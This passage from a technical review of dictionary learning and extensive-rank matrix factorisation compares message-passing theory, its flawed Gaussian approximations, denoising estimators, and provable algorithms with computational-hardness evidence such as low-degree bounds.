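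Non-zero means are another problem, because the derivation of state evolution assumes that the entries of at least one matrix average to zero. If the entries of F have a positive mean, all the atoms share a common direction, and their interference adds up instead of averaging out. The theory allows coefficients with a non-zero mean as long as the dictionary's mean is zero, which matters for SAEs because their codes cannot be negative. When the matrix is known, the usual remedy is mean removal, which separates the constant part of the matrix, treats its contribution as a few extra unknowns, and runs AMP on the rest.

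### Damping and learned parameters

The simplest way to stabilise the iteration is damping, which moves only part of the way to each new estimate:

F̂ ← (1 − β)F̂_old + βF̂_new, with β between 0 and 1,

and likewise for the codes. This leaves the possible stopping points unchanged but reduces overshooting. A small β makes the algorithm slow, so Parker and colleagues adjust it during the run. Their method needs an objective that should rise from one iteration to the next, so that the algorithm can shorten any step that lowers it.

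The choice of objective affects how well this works. Parker and colleagues used the variational mean-field objective, which treats all the unknowns as independent. For each data entry, it subtracts v/(2Δ), where v = V − Δ is the part of the predicted variance due to uncertainty about F and X. Kabashima and colleagues prefer the Bethe free entropy, which is stationary at AMP's fixed points and subtracts only ½ ln(1 + v/Δ). At v = 0.1 and Δ = 0.0001, the two penalties are 500 and about 3.5. When noise is weak, the mean-field objective therefore penalises uncertainty far more heavily, even though uncertainty is unavoidable early in a run. Kabashima and colleagues also suggest maximising the Bethe expression directly, without iterating AMP, which researchers have tried in compressed sensing.

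BiG-AMP can also estimate the parameters of the distributions, using expectation-maximisation. After each iteration it updates the assumed density, mean and variance of the coefficients to fit the current estimates, and the noise variance to fit the current residuals. If the form of a distribution is unknown, a mixture of Gaussians can be used instead. Parker and colleagues also give two strategies for choosing the number of atoms. For coefficients that depend on one another, they point to an extension that adds hidden variables linking them.

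Learning the parameters makes the algorithm more stable and more widely applicable. Kabashima and colleagues explain that the parameter updates are equivalent to enforcing the Nishimori identities, so they return the iteration to the regime where the theory holds. Kabashima and colleagues believe this partly explains why BiG-AMP converges better.

Other variants change the linear steps. Vector AMP has bilinear versions, and unitary AMP first rotates the data using its singular vectors. Lifting instead replaces each product of two unknowns with a single new unknown, which makes the problem linear but greatly increases the number of unknowns.

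### Measured performance

Parker and colleagues compared BiG-AMP with leading algorithms for matrix completion, robust PCA and dictionary learning, on synthetic and real data. They report that it was often the most accurate and that its running times were competitive. For dictionary learning, *Bilinear Recovery using Adaptive Vector-AMP* (2018) lists the main competitors as K-SVD, which alternates between coding the samples and updating the atoms; SPAMS, an online method; and ER-SpUD, a method for square dictionaries. In its summary of the results, BiG-AMP matched or beat these solvers in speed and in the range of problems it could solve.

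Beating other solvers is a weaker test than reaching the predicted threshold. Kabashima and colleagues ran the published BiG-AMP code on dictionary learning and robust PCA, and it did not reach the performance they had predicted. Neither group's implementation had therefore confirmed their threshold of 3.84 samples per atom, which was calculated for infinite matrices.

*Bilinear Generalized Vector Approximate Message Passing* (2020) introduced BiG-VAMP, a variant of BiG-AMP that reconstructed matrices with non-Gaussian entries more accurately than the original and two other message-passing methods. The tests included dictionary learning, but the phase diagram is for matrix completion, using 1,000-by-500 matrices with ranks of 1 to 100 and 20 per cent of the entries observed. An overcomplete dictionary is a different regime because it has more atoms than dimensions.

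The closest recent match between a bilinear algorithm and its theory is also for incomplete data. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (Cavaliere, Nagasawa and colleagues, 2026) studies a large collection of unknown vectors. In the matrix version, each measurement is a noisy inner product of two of these vectors, possibly with known random weights on the components. The number of measurements is proportional to the number of unknowns, so the measurements cover only a vanishing fraction of all pairs. Message passing on finite systems agreed with state evolution. The random weights did not change the predictions for large systems, but they greatly improved convergence, so even fairly small systems matched the theory.

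Their vectors had Gaussian or ±1 entries rather than sparse ones, and the agreement depends on measuring so few pairs that the algorithm can ignore complex correlations between the unknowns. Cavaliere and colleagues found that the Gaussian assumption behind the older calculations fails for a fully observed matrix of full rank. In dictionary learning every entry of Y is also observed, so errors in the predicted threshold may explain some of the mismatch between it and BiG-AMP.

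## Why the early thresholds are not exact, and what replaces them

The replica calculation and the message-passing equations both treat the predicted data entries as jointly Gaussian and independent. Maillard and three colleagues showed that this assumption omits terms that remain significant however large the matrices are. Three of the four co-authored the 2016 theory, and they report that they have known about the flaw since 2017. The message-passing thresholds of 2 and 3.84 samples per atom are therefore approximations. The counting bound is more reliable, although nobody has proved that it is sufficient for overcomplete dictionaries.

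Most of the work on replacing the old theory concerns a simpler problem, in which both factors are the same matrix:

Y = √(λ/n) XXᵀ + Z.

Here X is an n × r matrix with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. This is the symmetric spiked model again, but with r growing in proportion to n. Results for this model apply to the dictionary model FX only by analogy.

### The missing correlations

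Take two rows μ and ν of the data matrix and two columns l and l′. They meet in four entries, the corners of a rectangle. In the planted model, the noiseless values z at any two of these corners are uncorrelated. But the product of all four has a positive average, because each atom i contributes the term

F_μi² F_νi² X_il² X_il′²,

which is never negative. Summing over atoms gives an average of ρ²/N. With 1,000 atoms and 200 of them active, this is only 0.00004. However, 500 dimensions and 2,000 samples form about 250 billion rectangles, and their contributions all have the same sign on average. As a result, three corners of a rectangle carry a little information about the fourth.

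If the values were jointly Gaussian with no pairwise correlations, the average for a rectangle would be exactly zero. Maillard and colleagues test joint Gaussianity by adding up the averages for all rectangles, with Gaussian factors of unit variance, and dividing by N³. The result tends to α²γ² instead of zero. The central limit theorem makes each value nearly Gaussian, but it does not make all of the values, which number on the order of N², jointly Gaussian.

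To find out what the mistake changes, they expanded the free entropy in a series, using a method physicists call the Plefka–Georges–Yedidia expansion. They fixed the mean and variance of every unknown and multiplied the interaction between the unknowns by a number η. At η = 0 the unknowns are independent and the free entropy is easy to compute. The corrections are a power series in η, and setting η = 1 restores the original problem.

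Up to second order, the series gives exactly the equations that the algorithm of Kabashima and colleagues satisfies once it has stopped changing. BiG-AMP relies on the same approximation. In the symmetric model, the third order adds

(1/6) r^(−3/2) Σ g_ij g_jk g_ki v_ia v_ja v_ka,

where the sum runs over all columns a and all triples of different rows i, j and k. Here g_ij measures how far a data entry lies from its predicted value, and v_ia is the remaining variance of an entry of X. The dictionary model has no such triangles, because its rows and columns refer to different things. Its first missing term is of fourth order and runs around the rectangles:

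(1/4) Σ g_μl g_νl g_νl′ g_μl′ e_μi e_νi c_il c_il′,

where e and c are again the variances of the dictionary entries and coefficients.

This term does not vanish, as a rough count shows. The sum has about N⁵ terms, and the two dictionary variances contribute a factor of about 1/N². The product of the residuals g around a rectangle averages about 1/N, because the residuals still contain the part of FX that the estimator has not yet explained, whereas products of independent residuals would have random signs and largely cancel. The whole term is therefore of order N², the same order as the free entropy.

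Maillard and colleagues conjecture that the full series gives the exact solution, for any kind of noise. They have not found a formula for all orders, and they could not turn the corrected equations into a working algorithm. When they iterated the third-order equations in the obvious way, the estimates either diverged or went to zero.

### A test with Gaussian factors

The old theory can be compared with an exact answer when the entries of X are Gaussian. In that case, multiplying X by any r by r rotation leaves XXᵀ unchanged and gives an equally probable matrix, so nobody can recover the individual columns. The remaining task is denoising, which means estimating XXᵀ from the noisy matrix Y.

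Since every rotation of the product is equally probable too, only its eigenvalues carry prior information. The Nishimori identities imply that the eigenvalues of a posterior sample have the same distribution as those of the true product, which is a known law. The calculation then reduces to an average over all rotations, called a Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, whose value for large matrices is also known. In the notation of Barbier and colleagues, the smallest possible error is

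(n/λr) [1 − (4π²/3) ∫ ρ_Y(y)³ dy],

where ρ_Y is the density of the eigenvalues of Y/√n. An error of 1 corresponds to ignoring the data.

An efficient algorithm reaches this error. The rotationally invariant estimator keeps the eigenvectors of Y and changes only the eigenvalues. It replaces each eigenvalue yᵢ of Y/√n by

[yᵢ − 2 × (average over j of 1/(yᵢ − yⱼ))]/√λ.

Noise pushes eigenvalues apart, and the correction undoes the average push. Maillard and colleagues ran this estimator on matrices with 3,000 rows, and its error matched the exact error.

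The old theory gives a different answer because, for Gaussian factors, it amounts to denoising each entry separately. Its predicted error is 1/(1 + λr/n). When r = n and λ = 1, the signal and the noise have the same variance in each entry. The old formula then gives an error of 0.50, while the exact formula, evaluated numerically, gives about 0.443.

Most of this difference comes from triangles. The (1, 2) entry of XXᵀ measures how similar rows 1 and 2 of X are. If Y₁₃ and Y₃₂ are both large, rows 1 and 2 both resemble row 3 and probably resemble each other. We can therefore estimate the entry from Y₁₂ and the sum of Y₁ₖYₖ₂ over all other rows k. The best linear combination of these two numbers has an error of 0.444, which is almost optimal.

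In the symmetric model, the old approximation improves as r/n increases, because the entries of XXᵀ then behave more like independent numbers. Maillard and colleagues found that adding the third-order term helped considerably in this regime, although it did not give the exact error. The approximation need not be good for very overcomplete dictionaries, however, because the rectangle sum α²γ² also depends on the number of samples. At γ = 1/α, where the old theory predicts that message passing begins to learn, the sum equals 1 however overcomplete the dictionary is.

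### Describing the overlap by its spectrum

The test suggests that a single number cannot describe the overlap between two candidate solutions when the rank is large. *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (Barbier and Macris, 2021) proposed a spectral replica method that instead describes the overlap matrices by the distributions of their eigenvalues or singular values. The method integrates over the rotations with the same kind of integral as in the Gaussian case. This reduces the problem from about N² matrix entries to about N singular values.

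The method covers both the symmetric and the dictionary model. The entries of the factors can have any known distribution, but the noise must be Gaussian. Barbier and Macris believe that their formulas are exact, because their derivation uses the weakest assumption that still allows a replica-symmetric calculation. But the formulas require an optimisation over whole distributions, which Barbier and Macris solved only in a special case that they could check, so the formulas do not give a number to replace 3.84.

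### Recovering one column at a time

Another approach replaces the optimal estimator with a suboptimal one for which the calculation can be completed. *Matrix factorization with neural networks* (Camilli and Mézard, 2022) introduced decimation, which finds the columns of X one after another in the symmetric model. The posterior for the r estimated columns has the form of r copies of the same search problem, plus a repulsion term that prevents two copies from settling on the same true column. Decimation drops this term and solves one copy at a time.

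Each search is a known problem from the theory of neural networks. In a Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, the stored patterns are low points of an energy function, and a search that starts near a pattern ends close to it. Here the columns of X are the patterns and the data matrix supplies the connections. Once the search has found an estimate x̂ of a column, the procedure replaces Y by

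Y − √(λ/n) x̂x̂ᵀ

and searches again. The subtraction prevents it from finding the same column twice and also reduces interference between the remaining columns. But x̂ is never perfect, so each subtraction leaves an error behind that acts as extra noise in later searches.

*The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization* (Camilli and Mézard, 2023) extended the analysis to other distributions. For sparse columns whose non-zero entries all have the same size, the number of patterns the network can store grows without bound as the columns become sparser. The paper's search algorithm needs no prior hint about the columns and could recover all of them from small matrices. But according to Barbier and colleagues, the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with n, and decimation works only when the noise is fairly weak.

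Even so, Camilli and Mézard found that decimation can denoise XXᵀ more accurately than the rotationally invariant estimator. This result weighs against a conjecture in Semerjian's *Matrix denoising* (2024), which studied estimators that are polynomials in the data matrix. For rotationally invariant signals, the best polynomial approaches the rotationally invariant estimator as its degree increases. Semerjian conjectured that the same estimator is optimal more generally, and gave partial evidence for products XXᵀ with non-Gaussian entries. In its strong form, the conjecture would mean that knowing the distribution of the entries beyond their mean and variance never helps.

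### From denoising to factorisation

Barbier and colleagues reconciled the two results by finding a phase transition between them. They studied the symmetric model with r = n/2, first with entries equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then with an asymmetric distribution that takes the value √3 a quarter of the time and −1/√3 otherwise. For both, they computed the optimal error by Monte Carlo sampling from the posterior. They could do this only for small matrices, with n between 10 and 60, though the largest still has 1,800 unknown entries.

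At low signal-to-noise ratio λ, the optimal error was nearly the same as for Gaussian entries, and the rotationally invariant estimator achieved it. As λ increased, the optimal error suddenly fell well below the estimator's error, then decreased exponentially with λ rather than as a power of λ. The change was sharper in larger matrices, which suggests a first-order transition.

Below the transition, only denoising seems to be possible. In simulations with 60 rows and 30 columns, Barbier and colleagues paired the columns of each posterior sample with the true columns they best matched. The pairs overlapped no more than the best matches among random columns would. The posterior contains information about X only up to an unknown rotation, as with Gaussian entries. Above the transition, each sampled column closely matched one true column, and averaging the aligned samples gave an estimate of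 X up to the order and sign of its columns.

The strong conjecture must fail at high λ for any discrete distribution. For example, an entry that is +1 or −1 contains at most ln 2 nats of information, so the data cannot provide more than that per entry. For Gaussian entries, the information grows without limit as λ increases, so the two cases must differ once the Gaussian information exceeds ln 2.

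This proof does not cover Gauss-Bernoulli entries, because their non-zero values are continuous. Barbier and colleagues expect a transition for such distributions too but did not test it. They are probably right if the entries are sparse enough, based on a count of free real numbers. A Gaussian product XXᵀ with r ≤ n has about nr − r²/2 of them, whereas a sparse X has ρnr. At high λ, each one adds about ½ ln λ to the information. If ρ is less than 1 − r/(2n), the information should grow more slowly for the sparse matrix, so the two information curves have to separate.

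To predict the transition, Barbier and colleagues derived equations for the high-λ phase in a new way. They singled out one row of X, treated its interaction with the others exactly, and approximated the rest. The result is

q = 1 − mmse(s), with s = λq/[1 + λ(r/n)(1 − q²)],

where q is the overlap with the true matrix. When r/n is close to zero, s becomes λq and this is the recursion of the low-rank theory. For larger ranks, it is the same equation that the replica method of Sakata and Kabashima gives for the symmetric model. In the high-λ phase, it agreed closely with the simulations. Barbier and colleagues therefore conjecture that the old equations are exact once the factors can be found, and wrong before that. Earlier tests had missed this because they used Gaussian entries, for which the factors can never be found.

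The full prediction uses the Gaussian formula for the mutual information at low λ and the old equations at high λ, with the transition where the two curves cross. For r = n/2 and entries of ±1, they cross at λ ≈ 9.1. In the simulations the change came at a lower λ, mostly because the matrices were small. The order and signs of the columns can't be recovered from the data, and in a small matrix they are a noticeable share of the total information. With 40 rows and 20 columns, this loss lowers the maximum mutual information from 0.693 to 0.623 per entry. Correcting for it moves the expected transition to λ of about 7.1 or 7.2, in the middle of the range where the simulated error drops.

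Finding the factors appears to be computationally hard throughout the high-λ phase. Barbier and colleagues ran ordinary Monte Carlo sampling on matrices with 40 rows and 28 columns. Above λ ≈ 7.5, a run from a random start did worse than the rotationally invariant estimator. Averaging 32 such runs only matched that estimator, whereas a run started from the true X did much better. The simulations of the optimal error had used a more elaborate sampling method that is impractical for estimating X. A strong enough signal makes recovery easy in the low-rank problem, but they found no easy phase here, even at high λ. The slowness of Monte Carlo sampling does not rule out a faster algorithm of another kind.

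### Which early predictions are likely to survive

Nobody has yet drawn the corresponding phase diagram for the dictionary model. By analogy, the old equations should be reliable where they describe accurate recovery and unreliable where they describe failure or partial learning. The size of the rectangle term supports this. Without noise and close to exact recovery, the variances e and c shrink in proportion to V, the remaining variance of a data entry, while each residual g grows as 1/√V. The term is of order V⁴/V² = V², so it vanishes as V goes to zero.

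The counting bound for an overcomplete dictionary probably still holds for a related reason. The success solution dominates in the noiseless limit because its free entropy diverges. Correcting the failure solution's free entropy changes it by only a finite amount, so the success solution still dominates. This argument makes it plausible, but does not prove, that α/(α − ρ) samples per atom are enough in principle.

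The message-passing thresholds do not have this protection. The value 1/α comes from the stability of the failure solution, where the neglected terms are largest, and 3.84 is where the middle solution disappears. Maillard and colleagues conclude that the published state evolution does not correctly describe the algorithm's behavior, even for infinite matrices. The predictions for noisy data are also uncertain, because both competing free entropies are then finite and a correction can move the point where they cross. This affects the claim that the hard phase has disappeared at Δ = 0.01 for α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2. No published calculation gives the size or direction of these shifts.

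### Results from 2025 and 2026

The old approximation becomes accurate when the data contain few loops. In the sparsely measured problem of Cavaliere and colleagues, the number of vectors grows faster than any power of the number of measurements per vector, so short loops such as triangles and rectangles are too rare to matter.

*Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves formulas for the mutual information and the smallest possible error in a related problem, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix. The theorems cover rectangular matrices, but they concern the matrix as a whole rather than the recovery of sparse factors.

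The denoising theory is also useful for neural networks whose hidden layer grows in proportion to the input. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes a solution in which the hidden units of the trained network align with those of the network that generated the data. For some target functions, the tested algorithms had difficulty reaching this solution. With binary weights, Monte Carlo sampling got stuck in a worse one. With Gaussian weights, the optimiser Adam and another sampling method sometimes reached it, but in a time that grew exponentially with the input dimension.

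For non-Gaussian noise, changing only the singular values is no longer optimal, because the individual entries also carry information. *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both the singular values and the entries to denoise rectangular matrices Y = L + S, where L is a rotationally invariant signal and S has independent entries from a known distribution. The algorithm alternates between shrinking the singular values of Y minus the current estimate of S and applying a scalar denoiser to each entry of Y minus the current estimate of L. After each step, a correction removes the part of the output error that is correlated with the input noise, much as the memory term does in AMP.

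In the main example, S is sparse, so the task is to separate a low-rank matrix from a few large errors. With 2,000 by 2,000 matrices, a signal of rank 600 and errors in 15 per cent of the entries, the measured error closely matched the prediction at every iteration. The algorithm succeeded over a wider range of ranks and error densities than BiG-AMP and two other methods. The prediction relies on a conjecture that the noise entering each step acts like Gaussian noise.

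Given that conjecture, He and colleagues proved when the predicted error goes to zero. For an n by n matrix of rank r with a fraction ρ of corrupted entries, it cannot do so if

2(r/n) − (r/n)² + ρ > 1.

This is another counting bound. A matrix of rank r has 2nr − r² free numbers, the errors add ρn², and the data contain n² numbers. In the example, the ratio of unknowns to data is 0.66. When this ratio is only a little below 1, recovery can also depend on the size of the errors, and larger errors can help because they are easier to identify.

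The result does not carry over to overcomplete dictionaries. They have more atoms than dimensions, so FX has full rank and the first two terms already add up to 1. The algorithm uses only the singular values of the signal. To handle this case, it would also have to use the sparsity of the codes.

### Status of the main claims

The first row of the table holds because, below the counting bound, a typical product FX has a continuous family of factorisations with non-zero coefficients in the same positions, even when the lengths of the atoms are fixed.

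| Claim | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact noiseless recovery needs at least α/(α − ρ) samples per atom | Dictionary, FX | Proved |
| Any larger number of samples per atom is enough with unlimited computation | Dictionary, FX | Conjectured |
| AMP begins to learn at 1/α samples per atom, and recovers everything above 3.84 for α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 | Dictionary, FX | Approximate |
| The 2016 formulas give the optimal error and the hard phase for noisy data | Dictionary, FX | Approximate |
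| The rotationally invariant estimator has the smallest denoising error for Gaussian factors | Symmetric, XXᵀ | Proved |
| A similar estimator is optimal for the product of two Gaussian factors | Rectangular, FX with dense codes | Conjectured |
| The rotationally invariant estimator stops being optimal at high λ for discrete entries | Symmetric, XXᵀ | Proved |
| The factors become recoverable at λ ≈ 9.1 for r = n/2 and entries of ±1 | Symmetric, XXᵀ | Conjectured |
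| An explicit value for the optimal denoising error with sparse codes and noise | Dictionary, FX | Open |

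## Algorithms with guarantees and evidence of computational hardness

The message-passing thresholds have not been proved. Computer scientists have proved that other algorithms recover dictionaries in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. The proofs assume more samples than the physics calculations do, and usually much sparser codes.

### Square dictionaries

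Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed to be the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee. It covers noiseless data and square dictionaries, where M = N and F is invertible. Each row of X, which lists one atom's coefficients in all the samples, is therefore a linear combination of the rows of Y. Combining several rows of X fills in zeros, so the rows of X are the sparsest of these combinations. Spielman and colleagues proved that order N log N samples make the factorisation unique up to order and scale. If each sample has only a few active atoms, about that many samples are needed for every atom to appear at least once.

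To find the sparse rows, their algorithm ER-SpUD solves many linear programs of the form

minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1,

where r is one of the samples or the sum of two. The constraint rules out w = 0. Writing z = Fᵀw turns the objective into ‖zᵀX‖₁ and the constraint into bᵀz = 1, where b is the code of r. The hope is that the best z has a single non-zero entry, at the largest coefficient of b, because wᵀY is then a row of X.

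This works only if k is below about √N. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a z with one non-zero entry has an objective value of kP/N, because its atom is active in a fraction k/N of the samples. Now suppose z is spread evenly over the k active atoms of r, with weight 1/k on each. A typical sample contains about k²/N of these atoms, and their contributions have random signs, so they add up to about √(k²/N)/k = 1/√N. The objective value over all P samples is then P/√N, which is lower than kP/N when k exceeds √N. Spielman and colleagues proved that linear programs of this kind fail when k is above order √(N log N).

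Their proof of success requires on the order of N² log² N samples for N atoms, or about 48 million for 1,000 atoms, ignoring constant factors. They conjectured that N log N, or about 7,000, would be enough. Two later papers, *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016), proved this for a slightly modified version of the algorithm.

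### Overcomplete dictionaries, step by step

With more atoms than dimensions, the rows of Y span only M of the N dimensions that the rows of X span, so this method fails. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) instead looks for samples that share an atom. The paper assumes that the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that no two unit-length atoms have an inner product above μ/√M for some small μ. Random dictionaries satisfy this. The non-zero coefficients must have random signs and magnitudes between 1 and a constant, which excludes Gaussian coefficients, some of which are close to zero.

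The algorithm starts by computing the inner product of every pair of samples. If two samples share no atoms, their inner product is a sum of k² small terms with random signs, typically of size k/√M. One shared atom adds a term of size at least 1. With M = 40,000 dimensions and k = 20 active atoms per sample, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a threshold of ½ separates the two cases. The algorithm then builds a graph with one node per sample and connects two nodes when their inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value.

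An edge shows that two samples share an atom but not which one. Sample 1 may share one atom with sample 2 and a different one with sample 3. To tell whether three samples have an atom in common, the algorithm counts the other samples that are connected to all three. If they do share an atom, a new sample connects to all three with probability at least k/(2N), because it only has to contain that atom and avoid their other ones. If they do not, the new sample has to meet them at two or more different atoms, which has probability at most

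k⁶/N³ + 3k³s/N²,

where s is the total number of atoms shared by the three pairs. For 100,000 atoms, k = 20 and s = 2, the two probabilities are 0.0001 and about 0.000005. Counting common neighbours in a large data set therefore settles the question, provided k is well below N^(2/5). Tests on larger groups of samples bring this limit close to √N.

Next, the algorithm picks a random edge and collects every sample that passes the triple test with its two endpoints. If the endpoints share exactly one atom, the result is the cluster of all samples containing that atom. If they share two, the result merges two clusters, and the algorithm deletes it when it finds a smaller cluster containing the same endpoints. Each sample ends up in k clusters, one for each of its active atoms.

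The shared atom appears with both signs in a cluster, so averaging all the samples would give roughly zero. But when two samples in the cluster share only that atom, the sign of their inner product shows whether their coefficients have the same sign. The algorithm can therefore split the cluster by sign and average the larger part, where the other atoms cancel and leave an estimate of the shared one. Alternatively, it can take the direction of largest variance in the cluster. Arora, Ge and Moitra note that this method also works for coefficients with a non-zero mean, though extra samples cannot make its error arbitrarily small. For noiseless data, alternately updating the codes and the atoms then refines the dictionary quickly.

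The simplest version needs on the order of (N²/k² + Nk²) log N samples, plus a term that depends on the final accuracy. In the example with 100,000 atoms, that is about 750 million samples, or 7,500 per atom, ignoring constant factors.

Agarwal and co-authors independently found algorithms for incoherent overcomplete dictionaries. One is a form of alternating minimisation that needs a good starting dictionary. According to Arora, Ge and Moitra, these algorithms require k to be at most about M^(1/4) or M^(1/6), well below √M.

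The pair test fails at densities well below those that physicists study. With 500 dimensions and 200 of 1,000 atoms active, two samples share 40 atoms on average, and the noise in their inner product is about 9. The test also fails in the largest synthetic setting of Choi and colleagues, where the noise is about 2.2. Their method succeeded there, so the theorem's conditions are far from necessary.

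### Denser codes

*More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that works for k up to order M divided by a power of log M. It compares dimensions instead of samples. When an atom is active, the dimensions in which it has large entries tend to rise together, so the algorithm searches all small sets of dimensions for ones that show this pattern. It then expands each promising set into an estimate of a whole atom. The theorem requires every atom to have some large entries and to overlap little with the others. Gaussian dictionaries fail the first condition because each atom affects all dimensions slightly. Searching all the sets takes quasi-polynomial time, in which the exponent grows as a power of log N.

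*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that intersects the subspaces spanned by the active atoms of individual samples. If several samples have exactly one atom in common, their subspaces should intersect only along that atom. For a dictionary of N atoms with k active in each sample, the algorithm intersects log(2N)/log(N/k) subspaces at a time, rounded up, which keeps the expected number of accidentally shared atoms at or below one half. When 200 of 1,000 atoms are active, this means five subspaces. The paper proves that order N log² N intersections are enough to find every atom.

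*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) proves the theorem that comes closest to the physics regime. If a direction u is an atom, its inner product with a sample is usually small and occasionally large, so the high moments of this inner product are large compared with its variance. Finding the best u means maximising a polynomial with many misleading local maxima. The sum-of-squares method instead solves a convex problem, a semidefinite program whose variables stand for the moments of a distribution over u.

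Barak and colleagues proved that their method runs in polynomial time if the active fraction ρ is at most N^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. If ρ is a sufficiently small constant, as in the physics calculations, it takes time N^(O(log N)). For 1,000 atoms, N^(ln N) is about 5 × 10²⁰. The method does not require incoherence, but it recovers atoms only approximately.

| Algorithm | Dictionary | Active atoms per sample | Running time |
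|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, invertible | Up to order √N | Polynomial |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Incoherent | Up to about √M | Polynomial |
| Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues | Atoms with large entries and little overlap | Up to M/polylog(M) | Quasi-polynomial |
| Barak and colleagues | Up to a constant factor overcomplete | Up to N^(1−δ) | Polynomial |
| Barak and colleagues | Up to a constant factor overcomplete | A small constant fraction of N | Quasi-polynomial |

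These theorems are all consistent with the predicted hard phase because the number of samples each algorithm uses grows faster than linearly in N. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the hard phase is predicted to lie between 1.67 and 3.84 samples per atom.

### Worst-case hardness

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary with the sparsest exact codes for a data set is NP-hard, even for square dictionaries, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Tillmann also showed that, for any ε > 0, no such algorithm can guarantee a number of non-zero coefficients within a factor of 2^((log M)^(1−ε)) of the minimum unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

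These results give little evidence that the problem is hard for random dictionaries. The proof converts a graph-cutting problem into a specially constructed data matrix of zeros and ones, and there is no evidence that random data resemble such a matrix. Although the square problem is NP-hard in general, ER-SpUD efficiently solves random cases of it.

Tillmann's results do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. For example, a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(n/log n) would refute that hypothesis but still be far slower than quasi-polynomial.

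### The low-degree method

For random problems, most evidence of hardness comes from ruling out a large class of algorithms. The low-degree method considers all polynomials in the data up to some degree D and asks whether any of them can distinguish data with a hidden signal (planted) from pure noise (null). It measures this by the advantage,

max over f of |𝔼_planted f − 𝔼_null f| / (standard deviation of f under the null),

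where f ranges over polynomials of degree at most D. If the advantage stays bounded as the problem grows, no such polynomial separates the two cases reliably. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) states the common conjecture that, for a broad range of problems, polynomials of degree O(log n) do as well as the best polynomial-time algorithms. They can imitate many spectral methods and AMP. The bounds themselves are theorems and rest on no complexity hypothesis, but how far they count as evidence against all efficient algorithms is disputed, and Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, devotes part of a survey to the question.

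The low-degree result closest to dictionary learning concerns a single sparse direction. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (Mao and Wein, 2021) studies P samples that are Gaussian in every direction except one, where the coefficients are Gauss-Bernoulli with the same variance, so the sparse direction first differs from the others in its fourth moment. The paper's spectral method weights each sample by how far its squared length exceeds the average and computes the leading eigenvector of the weighted covariance. This finds the direction when P is much larger than both M and (ρM)². When P is much smaller than (ρM)², no low-degree polynomial can even detect that a sparse direction exists. Both conditions ignore logarithmic factors.

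*Finding a sparse vector in a subspace* (Qu, Sun and Wright, 2014) showed that, with unlimited computation, a fixed multiple of M samples is enough if ρ is a small constant. For M = 1,000 dimensions and ρ = 0.2, (ρM)² is 40,000, so the gap is large, and it grows with M.

For a square dictionary, ρM equals k, and the condition becomes P > k². This is consistent with results for ER-SpUD, which succeeds with about N log N samples for k up to about √N, roughly where k² reaches the number of samples. If the same limit applied to dictionary learning in general, efficient recovery at a fixed density would need on the order of N² samples, whereas the old message-passing theory predicts a fixed multiple of N.

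The limit may not carry over to dictionary learning, because every atom there has sparse coefficients and an algorithm might exploit the sparsity of all the atoms together. But the old theory is least reliable about how learning starts, and Barbier and colleagues found no easy phase in their simulations of the symmetric model, so the true hard phase could be much wider than predicted.

### Exceptions to the low-degree prediction

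Some efficient algorithms succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. Gaussian elimination solves exact linear equations over a finite field, but it fails with even a small amount of noise. Lattice basis reduction, which searches for exact integer relations between numbers, is more relevant here. If the non-zero coefficients of the planted direction are all equal in size, it recovers the direction exactly from only M + 1 noiseless samples. Mao and Wein note that lattice basis reduction does not apply to Gauss-Bernoulli coefficients, and they still expect their condition to hold for discrete coefficients with enough noise.

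For this reason, Samuel Hopkins's formal low-degree conjecture (2018) covers only problems with noise and symmetry. In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, Holmgren and Wein (2020) used error-correcting codes to show that both conditions matter. For real-valued data, they refuted the original version, in which the noise replaces a few entries and leaves the rest exact, because one unchanged real number can hold a large block of encoded data. They suggested adding a little noise to every entry instead.

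*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) then constructed a problem that meets all the conjecture's conditions and has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, even though polynomials of degree up to nearly n have zero advantage. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version. It constructed random graphs whose edges are generated by low-degree polynomials over the binary field, but in which every small set of edges has exactly the same distribution as independent coin flips. Multiplying entries of the adjacency matrix produces a larger matrix whose rank is lower than it would be for a truly random graph. Gaussian elimination detects this even after a small constant fraction of the edges has been replaced at random.

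*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a less artificial exception than codes and binary polynomials. In its problem, a small fraction of the samples lies on a subspace of very low dimension, while the rest fill the whole space and vary widely in length. An algorithm finds the subspace by checking small groups of samples for linear dependence, and it tolerates noise. The same approach could apply to dictionary learning if many samples had the same set of active atoms, but with 200 active atoms out of 1,000, chosen independently, such repetitions practically never occur.

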